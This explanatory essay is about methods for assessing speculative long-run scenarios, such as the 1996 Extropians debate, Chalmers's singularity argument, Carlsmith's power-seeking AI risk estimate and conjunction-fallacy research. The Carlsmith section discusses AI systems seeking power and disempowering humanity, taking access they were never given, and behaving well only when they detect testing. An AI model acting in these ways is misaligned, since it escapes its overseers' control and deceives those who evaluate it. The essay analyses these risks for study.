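# How to assess speculative long-run scenarios: explicit assumptions versus general principles

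## What does it mean to assess a speculative scenario?

A speculative scenario describes a course of future events that has no close precedent or direct test. Examples include a machine that outthinks all of humanity and a civilisation that spreads from star to star. Philosophers, economists, futures researchers and people who work on artificial intelligence have argued about such scenarios for decades, and they have two main ways of judging them. One is to write out what the scenario assumes and then test or weigh each assumption. The other is to apply a broad regularity, such as natural selection or economic competition, and ask whether it makes the scenario inevitable or impossible. The same person often does both within a paragraph, which makes it hard to tell what two people disagree about.

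A dispute from September 1996 is small enough to examine in detail. It ran for about three weeks, under the subject line "Darwinian Extropy", on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum where people argued about the far future of technology. The main parties were Dan Clemmensen, who admitted that he was not an economist, and Robin Hanson, then at Caltech, who relied heavily on economic reasoning.

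### One mind per star

The list's members were arguing about what they called "SI". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who joined late in the month, suggested reading the letters as "Super Intelligence" and took the term to mean an entity far more intelligent than any human or existing group of humans. Robbins (1996) had started the thread in *Darwinian Extropy* by doubting that such entities would consume every resource within reach, because if they were insatiable, some of them should have consumed all the stars by now, unless humanity happens to be first.

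In *Re: Darwinian Extropy*, Clemmensen (1996) replied with a scenario in which an SI uses up its own star system completely and never leaves it. The SI wants as much computing speed and capacity as it can get, so it adds all its mass to its computer at home, where signals aren't delayed by light-years of distance. A probe sent to another star would eventually make up for the mass lost in launching it, but the SI runs so fast that it would have to wait a huge number of computing cycles. It might even turn itself into a neutron star, because a smaller radius shortens the signalling delays.

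Clemmensen's scenario was a response to the Great Filter, an argument that Hanson had been circulating. In a later version, *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) listed nine steps from a suitable star system to an explosion of life across the universe. He observed that nothing among the billion trillion stars in view seems to have completed them all, so at least one step must be far harder than it looks. Clemmensen thought this argument had a gap, because SIs might be common and all stay at home.

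Hanson answered on 9 September with two objections. The first was that a star system has many components with different values, and even if most of them lost interest in growth, some would want to explore for its own sake. The second concerned discount rates.

A discount rate is how much a decision-maker marks down a benefit for each year of waiting. At a rate r, a benefit that arrives after T years must be at least (1 + r)^T times as large as the benefit forgone today for the wait to be worthwhile. If an interstellar probe takes 1,000 years to yield a benefit, it must return roughly 1.5 × 10^21 times the original investment at 5 per cent a year, but only 2.7 times at 0.1 per cent. Clemmensen's scenario depends almost entirely on that rate, and Hanson argued that competition shapes it. Suppose that a star system holds many agents with different rates. While the local economy grows, the agents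 whose rates best fit the feasible growth rate come to dominate. Once the system reaches its limits and growth stops, agents who value longer and longer time scales gain influence, until voyages to other stars start to look attractive.

Clemmensen noticed that both objections assumed more than one SI in a star system, while he was assuming exactly one. A single SI that had run out of local matter would analyse its next move exhaustively, and it might find only one logical conclusion, that resources outside the system are uneconomical. Every other SI would then reach the same conclusion.

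On 10 September Hanson replied that whether something is economical depends on the preferences of whoever is deciding, so it cannot be settled by logic alone. Clemmensen therefore needed a process that makes preferences everywhere converge on giving almost no weight to the distant future. The one process Hanson knew of that makes preferences converge was evolutionary selection, and it seemed to favour the very preferences that the scenario ruled out.

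Clemmensen eventually named speed of thought as the process. He wrote on 22 September that any return from another star would come too late to be useful to a fast enough mind. Hanson could not see why hardware should determine a discount rate. Clemmensen then supplied the missing step: a probe can bring back only mass or information, and the SI could use the probe's mass to compute the information at home long before the probe reported. Hanson replied, "Not all information can be computed, if one doesn't have the right inputs".

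A premise is a single claim that must be true for a scenario to happen, stated so that it could be false. A general principle is a law, theorem or broad regularity that someone applies to a scenario without modelling its details.

| Claim | Who made it | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| One SI takes over each star system | Clemmensen | Premise |
| The SI wants more computing speed and capacity | Clemmensen | Premise |
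| To a fast enough mind, returns from other stars are worthless | Clemmensen | Premise, but one that must hold for every SI, so it works like a law |
| A star system's values are a mixture of its components' values | Hanson | Premise |
| Competition among agents shapes their discount rates | Hanson | General principle |
| Where nothing pushes conformity, expect diversity | Hanson | General principle, which he used as a default |

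Clemmensen and Hanson both combined explicit assumptions with general principles. Clemmensen's list of assumptions implicitly includes a universal law of discounting, which Hanson called "a remarkable claim" after restating it as a claim about any agent. Hanson's principle depends on an assumption about how many agents a star system contains.

### Possible, plausible, probable

Clemmensen repeatedly said he was claiming only plausibility. On 10 September he wrote that an SI would probably control its own internal architecture, so a model of the human mind as a committee of sub-personalities might not apply to it. He added that he was not arguing that his model was correct, "only that it's plausible". Two days later Hanson objected to the word "plausible". He granted that some unknown process could push every SI to the same motives, but said this made the conclusion only possible. If that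 were enough, he argued, anything short of a logical contradiction would count as plausible.

A scenario is possible if nothing known rules it out, plausible if a known process could bring it about, and probable if it is more likely than not. Some futures researchers define these terms in nearly the same way. *Time and Possibility* (2023) counts an event as possible when it does not contradict what we know, and notes that this is a weaker requirement than plausibility. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (2017) defines "possible" more broadly, including futures that depend on knowledge nobody has yet, such as warp drive. It reserves "plausible" for what could happen on our current understanding of physics and society. Van der Helm (2006), in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, complained that people in the field often use the three words interchangeably.

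The shift from "plausible" to "more likely" is easy to miss. In a side argument about how the first SI would arise, Anders Sandberg, another member of the list, expected a gradual succession of better and better minds. Clemmensen replied that this might be plausible but that his own version, in which one experimenter with a workstation rapidly improves himself and the machine together, was "more likely". A scenario can be more likely than its rival and still be improbable. Hanson objected that Clemmensen had not even shown his version to be plausible. He argued that people, companies and nations can all change themselves quickly, but that useful rapid change is much harder, and that Clemmensen had given no reason why it should be easier in this case.

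By 25 September Clemmensen had conceded a good deal. He wrote that he did not really believe SIs would behave as he had described, because he thought we could not understand their motives. He meant the story about computing and probes only as an example of a more general possibility, that SIs might decline to explore for some reason inherent in being an SI. By Hanson's standard the general version is worse than the example, which at least described a process.

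General principles also appeal most when motives are incomprehensible. If nobody can model a superhuman mind, perhaps some regularity holds whatever the mind is like. Hal Finney argued this on the same list two years later, in a discussion of the "singularity", the idea that superhuman intelligence will bring a sudden break in history (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He pointed out that a butterfly understands nothing about people but keeps away from large animals, which is a fairly good way to anticipate people with nets. He thought that Hanson's reasoning from selection might give humans a similarly crude but useful way to anticipate their successors.

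### What the principle needs in order to apply

A general principle comes with scope conditions, the circumstances that must hold before it applies to a case. For natural selection biologists have tried to write these down. Natural selection is change in a population because heritable differences among its members affect how many copies they leave, and the usual summary, which goes back to the biologist Richard Lewontin, has three parts:

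- **Variation:** the members of the population differ in some trait.
- **Heredity:** offspring resemble their parents in that trait more than they resemble unrelated members.
- **Differences in reproduction:** members with different versions of the trait leave different numbers of offspring.

*Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) quotes a textbook by Mark Ridley that presents natural selection as a logical argument from premises to a conclusion. In this argument, selection follows automatically if all the conditions hold and does not occur if any of them fails. So the most famous general principle in these debates depends on a short list of premises.

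The list of conditions is less exact than it looks. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of organism that always split into two, but type A takes one day to do it and type B takes two. Every individual leaves exactly two offspring, yet A doubles daily while B grows by a factor of √2 (about 1.41) a day, so after ten days one A has become 1,024 and one B only 32. A count of offspring therefore has to take into account how soon they are produced. A population can also satisfy the conditions and still not change, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, because selection sometimes keeps several variants in steady proportions.

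One place these conditions could hold in Clemmensen's universe is inside a single SI, if its parts differ in their goals, multiply at different rates and pass the goals on. Sandberg thought something like this was hard to avoid, because signals take time to cross a star system and a mind that size would be very slow unless its parts had much autonomy. He saw no reason why some of those parts would not set out on their own. Clemmensen answered that an SI controls its own architecture, which amounts to denying that the parts vary in any way the whole does not permit.

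Selection could also act between stars. If a few SIs send out probes, and the SIs that grow from those probes do the same, then only the SIs that send probes multiply. But if every SI stays at home, there is no variation in this respect and no reproduction, so selection cannot occur. Hanson's principle cannot by itself show that some SI will send out probes. For that, he relied on the default assumption that motives will be diverse across the whole visible universe. In the 1998 paper, he wrote that we should expect expansion as long as a society is "internally-competitive enough" for many members to hold and act on alternative views. In 2004, a separate dispute arose over whether competition alone is enough for natural selection.

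Bostrom later named the circumstance that Clemmensen had in mind. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. It could also form without conquest if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, which is the convergence that Hanson wanted explained. Clemmensen's SIs don't fit this definition perfectly, because Bostrom allows many singletons in one universe only if they are too far apart to affect one another, and SIs at neighbouring stars could reach each other if they cared to.

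### Testing without a second future

We can't assess a speculative long-run scenario simply by waiting or running an experiment. Hanson's paper allows up to a million years for the expansion to begin, and there is only one future to observe. A physicist can repeat a trial a thousand times and count the results, but a scenario about the fate of all intelligent life happens once or not at all, and a single outcome is weak evidence of how likely it was beforehand. The same problem applies to the past. *Where Are They?*, an essay that also addresses the lack of visible life in space, notes that nobody can rerun the history of life to get proper statistics on how hard each step was.

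Parts of a scenario can still fail, though, and the people on the list found several ways to make them fail.

Some premises can be checked by calculation. Bostrom worked out what Clemmensen's claim requires of the relation between an SI's capital (its mass, say) and its computing power. At every level of capital above some starting value, a slight loss would have to cut computing power greatly, while a slight gain would have to add almost nothing. The relation does not have that shape if an SI can run valuable computations in parallel to any considerable degree. Leitl (1996), writing in the same thread, argued that a self-copying probe is so small that the lost mass would be negligible. Hanson suggested that Clemmensen could support his claim by proving that every computer has some minimum discount rate. Such a proof "would be well worth publishing", Hanson wrote, though he thought Clemmensen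 was a long way from one.

The size of a premise's effect also matters, because a premise can be true of most cases and still explain too little to solve the puzzle. Hanson wrote that even if life from only one star system in ten wanted to see the distant universe up close, a filter of ten to the twentieth power would still need explaining.

Other premises have consequences that can be checked in the present. Clemmensen believed that an SI with a computer inside it would design better hardware and software, which would make it better at designing, in a rapid loop. He pointed to thirty years in which computing capability had doubled every 18 months. Hanson accepted the trend but doubted that it depended much on how clever the researchers were, and he proposed testing this against the labour market. Firms would hire far more researchers if progress were very sensitive to their number, and would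 pay a higher premium for IQ if it were very sensitive to that. He took the hiring and pay of the day, which anyone could check in 1996, as evidence that most of the cost of research lay in the grunge work of trying ideas out. The evidence is indirect because it concerns only human researchers within the human range of ability, and Hanson later argued the larger question again, at length, with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

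One inventive test in these papers uses evidence from the past. Hanson's 1998 paper considers someone who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, with expected times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. They will almost always fail, but when they succeed, the last three locks take on average 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours. Given success, the hard steps all take about equally long, however hard they are. So if several very hard steps lie between dead matter and humans, the fossil record should show major innovations at roughly even intervals, and we would not need to suppose that superintelligences stay at home to explain why we see no sign of life in the sky.

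Hanson counted about five such intervals, of up to 0.5, then 2.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 billion years. They are not very even, but the model predicts a lot of scatter. He was more worried about the dates themselves. Large complex cells appear in the fossil record around when the atmosphere filled with oxygen, which they need, so the 2.0 billion years may reflect how long oxygen took to rust the oceans' iron before it could build up in the air.

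## How is a scenario broken into premises that can be tested?

Clemmensen's premises came out one at a time over three weeks, mostly because Hanson kept asking for them. Writing the premises down at the start can prevent such a slow exchange. Breaking a scenario into testable premises takes five steps.

1. State the conclusion so that it could turn out false, with a date if possible. "Superintelligences stay at home" won't do, because it could mean most of them or all of them, and only "all" would explain an empty sky.
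2. Write premises that together entail the conclusion. If someone can accept every premise and still reject the conclusion without contradicting themselves, a premise is missing. Clemmensen's claim about fast minds had a gap of this kind until Hanson pressed him to fill it.
3. Give each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier premises are true.
4. Sort the premises by what could test them, such as a calculation, a measurement anyone can make now, the historical record, or nothing yet.
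5. Look for the cruxes, the premises whose truth or falsity would change someone's conclusion. Two people may disagree about four premises and find that only one of them makes any difference to where they end up.

The third step uses the chain rule of probability. For three premises A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where the upright bar means "given". The conditions matter because premises often stand or fall together. If A and B each have a 50 per cent chance but always come true together, the chance of both is 50 per cent. Someone who multiplies the two unconditional figures gets 25.

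### Chalmers's argument for the singularity

Philosophers often leave the numbers out. In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers (2010) gave a qualitative version of an argument that the statistician I. J. Good had made in 1965. Good described the same loop as Clemmensen, in which machines design better machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers set the argument out as premises and a conclusion so that readers can see exactly what an opponent has to deny and what else that denial would commit the opponent to.

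He began with definitions. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

- There will be AI (before long, absent defeaters).
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ (soon after, absent defeaters).
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ (soon after, absent defeaters).
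- Therefore, there will be AI++ (before too long, absent defeaters).

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban. Chalmers did not define a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity, because then the conclusion would only be that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

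Chalmers argued for each premise separately. One argument for the first premise is that the brain is a machine, that we will have the capacity to emulate it, and that an emulation would be an AI. Writing the argument out makes it clear that several famous critics of artificial intelligence deny different things. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that a computer could ever emulate human thought. John Searle and Ned Block accepted the emulation for the sake of argument but denied that it would have to have a mind. Chalmers could then answer them separately. He answered Searle and Block by stipulating that "intelligence" refers to behaviour, since a system that produces superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not it understands anything.

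The second premise depends on how people first produce AI. If they use what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems, AI+ should follow. Machine learning is probably extendible, but brain emulation may not be, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original.

The crucial assumption behind the third premise is what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. Chalmers also imagines an opponent who supposes that a 10 per cent gain yields only 5 per cent at the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The gains then never stop, but their total never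 exceeds about 21 per cent. In this example, whether the result is a superintelligence or a modest improvement depends only on this premise, which makes it a good candidate for a crux. Thorstad (2022) attacks this kind of assumption in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that the hypothesis needs scientifically implausible growth.

Chalmers also weakened the thesis so that it claims no more than the argument needs. It has to hold only for some type of system that we can build, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

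A percentage gain in intelligence also assumes that intelligence can be measured on a scale. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers does define them in the paper, but he admits that the argument could fail if the measure of intelligence were rescaled. He therefore offers a version that doesn't use the word "intelligence". It requires one capacity that can be used to increase itself, such as programming ability, and another that we care about and that rises with the first. This version is much easier to test, because one can check whether systems that program better help to produce systems that program better still.

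### Carlsmith's six premises

Chalmers assigned no probabilities to his three premises. Joseph Carlsmith assigned probabilities to his own premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, which funds research on such risks. His premises lead to a more worrying conclusion, that by 2070 AI systems will have permanently taken power from humanity and that this will be an existential catastrophe. He defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation.

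Carlsmith's premises concern what he calls APS systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as science, hacking or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans based on a reasonably accurate understanding of what gaining power over people would achieve. In the table below, the first two columns of figures show his probabilities and their running product. The last column shows what the final probability would be if he were certain of that row's premise and changed nothing else.

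| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the premises above | Product so far | Final answer if certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
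| 4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| 5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. The disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The product is 5.1 per cent, which Carlsmith rounds to 5. Because the figures are multiplied, doubling any one of them doubles the answer. Someone who raises only the chance that safe systems are difficult to build, from 40 to 80 per cent, gets 10.3 per cent. Someone who also doubles the chance that the damage grows into disempowerment gets 20.6. Even complete certainty about the sixth premise barely changes the result.

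An argument with Carlsmith would therefore be most productive if it focused on the two 40 per cent figures. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would not seek power in any circumstances. But the first of these premises only concerns the circumstances a system will actually meet, where its owners may monitor it and limit what it can do. A system also has to look attractive enough to deploy, and he expects ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems. He doubts the fifth premise because $1 trillion of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, and a world that has suffered that much might still bring the problem under control.

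In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he revised. A change in either of the 40 per cent figures could account for nearly all of the increase, but so could smaller changes in several premises.

He asks readers to treat all of these numbers as tentative. When he put in low and high estimates for each premise, the product ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40. A less than twofold difference on each premise is enough to produce this fortyfold range, since six premises at 46 per cent each give about 1 per cent and six at 86 per cent give about 40. His own central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also restated the argument with only three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent.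 This is a weak check, since he already knew the answer from the longer version.

The product is also a lower bound. If the six premises entail the catastrophe, it is at least as likely as all six being true together, but it could also happen with one of them false. For instance, people might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Multiplying a long list of estimates can cause other errors too, some of which he lists.

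Evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears most directly on the first two premises. Companies now sell AI agents, systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, so anyone can measure what the agents can do and how much customers will pay for them. This evidence bears on Carlsmith's main doubt about incentives, that collections of narrow, specialised systems might do the same work without planning. Tests before release and records of what deployed systems have done bear less directly on the third and fourth premises. If a system takes access it was never given, that shows such behaviour occurs, but not that safe systems are much harder to build, and the incident falls far short of $1 trillion of damage. Tests on present systems can't establish whether humanity would lose power permanently, and the sixth premise is partly a question of value.

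When a premise is too big to test, researchers can look for a smaller claim on which it depends. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises with related but not identical claims. One is that some AI systems will be able to identify themselves as AI systems and distinguish training from use. Researchers can already test models for this ability. It matters because a system that behaves well only during tests must be able to detect when it is being tested.

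### Nordhaus's economic tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus worked out which published statistics should change if a scenario's premise were true. In the scenario, progress in computing makes economic growth accelerate sharply, and he set the threshold at 20 per cent a year. Cheap computing isn't enough for this, because people need food and other goods that aren't information, and most production takes labour, energy and materials as well as information. The scenario therefore depends on the economic premise that information is a good substitute for everything else, which its supporters in computer science had mostly left implicit.

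Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which describes how strongly buyers switch between two things when their relative price changes. If σ is above 1, whatever is getting cheaper takes a growing share of spending. If it is below 1, the share shrinks, as happens when people buy only a little more of something that has become far cheaper. With two goods whose productivity grows at rates h₁ and h₂, the ratio of their shares changes each year at the rate

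(σ − 1)(h₁ − h₂).

If productivity grows at 10 per cent a year for computers and not at all for another good, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1.25, the ratio of spending on computers to spending on the other good rises by 2.5 per cent a year. At that rate, computers' share of spending grows from 2.0 to 2.6 per cent in a decade. Nordhaus found that almost exactly this happened in the United States after 2000.

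Substitution in production has larger effects, because the economy makes its own capital. If firms can readily replace labour with information capital, such as computers and software, information capital produces a growing share of output, including more information capital. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant labour force, capital that improves by 10 per cent a year, and σ at 1.25. Growth rose beyond the range of his chart after about 70 years, even though technology improved at a constant rate. In the same model with σ below 1, growth in output per person falls towards zero, however fast computers improve.

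He then derived one test from consumer spending and six from production, and applied them to American data.

| What should happen as a singularity approaches | Data | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods whose prices fall fastest | Up to 89 categories of consumption, 1929–2012 | A slight shift the other way | Negative |
| Productivity growth accelerates | Private business, 1949–2014 | Average of 1.3% a year, drifting slightly down | Negative |
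| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | Whole economy and non-farm business, 1948–2013 | Up by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive, about 100 years away |
| Capital goods get cheaper, relative to wages, at a growing rate | Private fixed assets, 1960–2012 | Yearly fall of 1.4%, then 1.5% in the 1990s, then 0.5% | Negative |
| Capital grows much faster than output | Private fixed assets, 1960–2012 | The ratio of capital to output fell slowly | Negative |
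| Information capital takes over the capital stock | Private fixed assets, 1960–2012 | Intellectual property products rose from 2.8% to 6.4% | Positive, more than 100 years away |
| Wage growth accelerates | Real hourly pay, 1960–2013 | Yearly growth of 1.8%, then 2.0% in the 1990s, then 1.1% | Negative |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity is not near. The table broadly shows five negative results and two positive ones, but the tests aren't equally good. The two positive tests use shares of current spending or income, so errors in measuring prices hardly affect them, and Nordhaus thought they were perhaps the most useful for that reason. But nobody understands very well why capital's share has risen, and part of the increase may come from housing or faulty measurement. The dates are weaker still, because he got them by extending recent trends until the share reached 80 per cent, which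 he called "clearly a primitive exercise", and in his own model growth speeds up along the way.

He also took seriously the complaint that official statistics miss the benefit people get from free online services. Assuming that people spend an hour and a half a day on the internet, a third of it for personal purposes, he valued the missing benefit at about $135 billion in 2015. That would add only 0.04 percentage points a year to productivity growth since 1995.

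The American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics published Nordhaus's final version in 2021. In a forum thread on it, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter accepted that the results count against an early singularity but thought Nordhaus was relying on a fairly small amount of short-term data and a very opinionated model. The figures in the table stop between 2012 and 2014, so they predate the present generation of AI. Nordhaus wanted the tests to serve as a running scoreboard, and they can, because government agencies still publish most of the series.

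### Scenario scrutiny

All of this work tests premises that somebody has already thought of. Telling the story in order can help find the missing ones by showing where it's unclear what happens next. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from October 2025, recommends doing this for policy proposals. The group had earlier written AI 2027, a detailed forecast in story form. It challenges anyone with a proposal to write a plausible course of events in which the proposal makes the world better. At every point, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that everyone involved has already done whatever best serves their interests.

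The group describes writing a scenario about what the American government should do, in which it wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had built a superhuman programmer. Its members noticed that a robust agreement would need ways to verify that the other side had stopped, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist. In the terms of the five steps, they had found a premise that their plan needed and nobody had written down. They then added a crash programme on verification earlier in the story, and it became one of their policy priorities.

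Other proposals fail because they don't follow the scenario far enough. Many strategies aim to beat China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual work. The group quotes the writer Gwern, who asks "Then what?" With a one-year lead, would the winner sabotage the Chinese programme, sell China a licence, or just enjoy the growth? Retraining displaced workers has been a sensible response to earlier kinds of automation. But if AI can do all office work, the scenario's writer has to say which jobs the workers move to and how long it will be before automated researchers master robotics and automate those jobs too.

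Sometimes the story goes well enough, but the policy plays no part in it. The group imagines an American company in 2027 whose most capable system speeds up its research fiftyfold and may be misaligned, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. A law that makes AI companies liable for the harm they cause would have little effect on whether the company shuts the system down. A supporter of liability can reply that the law addresses a different danger, such as criminals misusing AI. The group welcomes that answer because the two sides are then arguing about which scenario is more likely.

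Some readers objected to the equilibrium question, and one pointed out that governments often act on ego or whim. The group had already allowed for people who don't follow their interests, as long as the plan explains why. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog thought a plan could reasonably depend on an irrational president if its author could argue that he would be irrational in the required way. Making that argument turns a hidden assumption into a premise that other people can dispute.

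A proposal that passes all these tests may still be a bad one. The group compares a scenario to the blueprint a building firm submits with its bid, which the client should insist on seeing but which doesn't win the contract by itself. A story also has to follow a single path and can't easily show which details the author is sure about or which ones the outcome depends on. A list of premises with probabilities shows both, so it makes sense to write one alongside the story.

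Scenario planning is an older practice with a similar name, but its purpose is to prepare for several futures at once. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026 by GO-Science, the British government's science office, combines six critical uncertainties in different ways to produce five narratives. None includes any policy intervention by the British government, because officials are supposed to test their own policies against the narratives.

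## How do lists of premises and detailed stories mislead?

A detailed story tends to seem more probable than it is. A long list of premises can make a scenario seem less probable than it is, once someone has guessed a probability for each premise and multiplied them. When the list is of causes, readers also hardly notice what is missing. Psychologists have run experiments on added detail and on missing causes, some of them with professionals. There is much less evidence about multiplied premises, and people still argue about whether to call the problem a fallacy.

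### Convincing details

A story that contains claims A and B can't be more probable than B alone, because B comes true in every future where both do. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(B). Psychologists call a judgement that breaks this rule a conjunction fallacy.

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 per cent. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year, and their average was 0.47 per cent. The second estimate was more than three times the first, although relations are suspended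 in every case where both events happen. The gap was smaller for a pair of questions about oil. The average was 0.22 per cent for a 30 per cent drop in American oil consumption, and 0.36 per cent when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices.

Tversky and Kahneman, who published these results in 1983, thought the extra claim misled people by supplying a cause. To test this, they asked students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey. 58 per cent wrongly said that "he has had a heart attack and is over 55" was more probable than "he has had a heart attack". In another version, the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr G., whose age could not affect Mr F.'s heart, and the error rate fell to 29 per cent. Most long-run scenarios are chains of causes, so they contain a lot of this misleading kind of detail.

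The problem persists even when money is at stake. In another experiment, students could win $25 if a sequence they chose turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence can't turn up unless the shorter one does too, but its higher share of green makes it look more typical of the die. Among the students playing for real money, 65 per cent chose the longer one.

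The forecasters in Istanbul each saw only one version of the question, so their answers may well be partly defensible. The version about Poland raised a possibility that the other group may not have considered. If that possibility was a real danger, the people who read about it were right to give higher estimates, and the other group was wrong to overlook it. Even then, the forecasters' estimates depended on which possibilities the question happened to mention. This defence doesn't work for the students, because they compared both statements about Mr F. directly.

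In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky used the result to criticise futurists, asking readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to his predictions. Tversky and Kahneman were less dismissive of scenarios. They thought a scenario could stimulate the imagination or show that an outcome is feasible, but objected to using one as the main way to estimate a probability. One reason was that a story favours outcomes that come about through a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan. A plan can also fail in dozens of ways, each unlikely, and no single story can include them all.

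They also found a fairly simple remedy. When they asked students what percentage of men in the survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent of the students gave a higher figure for the second group. Only 25 per cent did so when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, and 11 per cent when they also estimated the number of men over 55 before estimating the combined group. A forecaster could do something similar by imagining 100 versions of the next decade and counting those in which each claim comes true. This may work less well, because a hundred decades are harder to picture than a hundred men in a health survey.

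### Missing causes

A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when some of the branches are missing. They used a tree for a car that won't start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the figures.

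Some people saw the whole tree, and others saw one with three of the named branches removed. Everyone divided 100 failures to start among the branches they saw. The instructions warned that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. Anyone who saw the shortened tree and took this warning seriously would have put the missing branches' share under "all other problems". The answers of people who saw the whole tree show how large that category should have been.

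| Who | Branches removed | "All other problems" should have been | What they put |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues judged them almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing share into the last category, while students with the same tree moved only 16 per cent. There were very few mechanics, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* describes a similar pattern, in which people who knew more about the subject did better but still did not adjust fully.

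In a follow-up experiment, people who saw a tree with branches missing thought the car was less likely overall to fail to start. This effect matters more for long-run scenarios, because someone who reads a short list of threats to civilisation may underestimate the total danger as well as the threats the list leaves out.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons why people adjust so little for causes missing from a fault tree. People may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. If they have good reason for that trust, they aren't making much of a mistake.

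Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In their theory the judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)],

where s is support, meaning how strong the evidence for a description seems to the person judging it. Spelling out what a description includes, which they call unpacking, usually increases its support. Suppose that "death by accident" has a support of 2 and "death from any other cause" has 8, so that accidents get 20 per cent. If someone replaces the first description with "death by traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", its support might rise to 3. The judged probability is then 3/11, or 27 per cent, although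 the event hasn't changed. Unpacking the alternative lowers the figure in the same way.

This also happens to people who make such judgements for practical purposes. In a 2012 experiment, 32 men with experience of planning searches considered a fictional case of a missing person. Those who first thought through five ways the person could have left the search area put a higher probability on the person being outside it than those who first broke down the possibility that the person was still inside. Support theory doesn't fit every result, however. It implies that the probabilities people give to a claim and to its denial add up to 100 per cent, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

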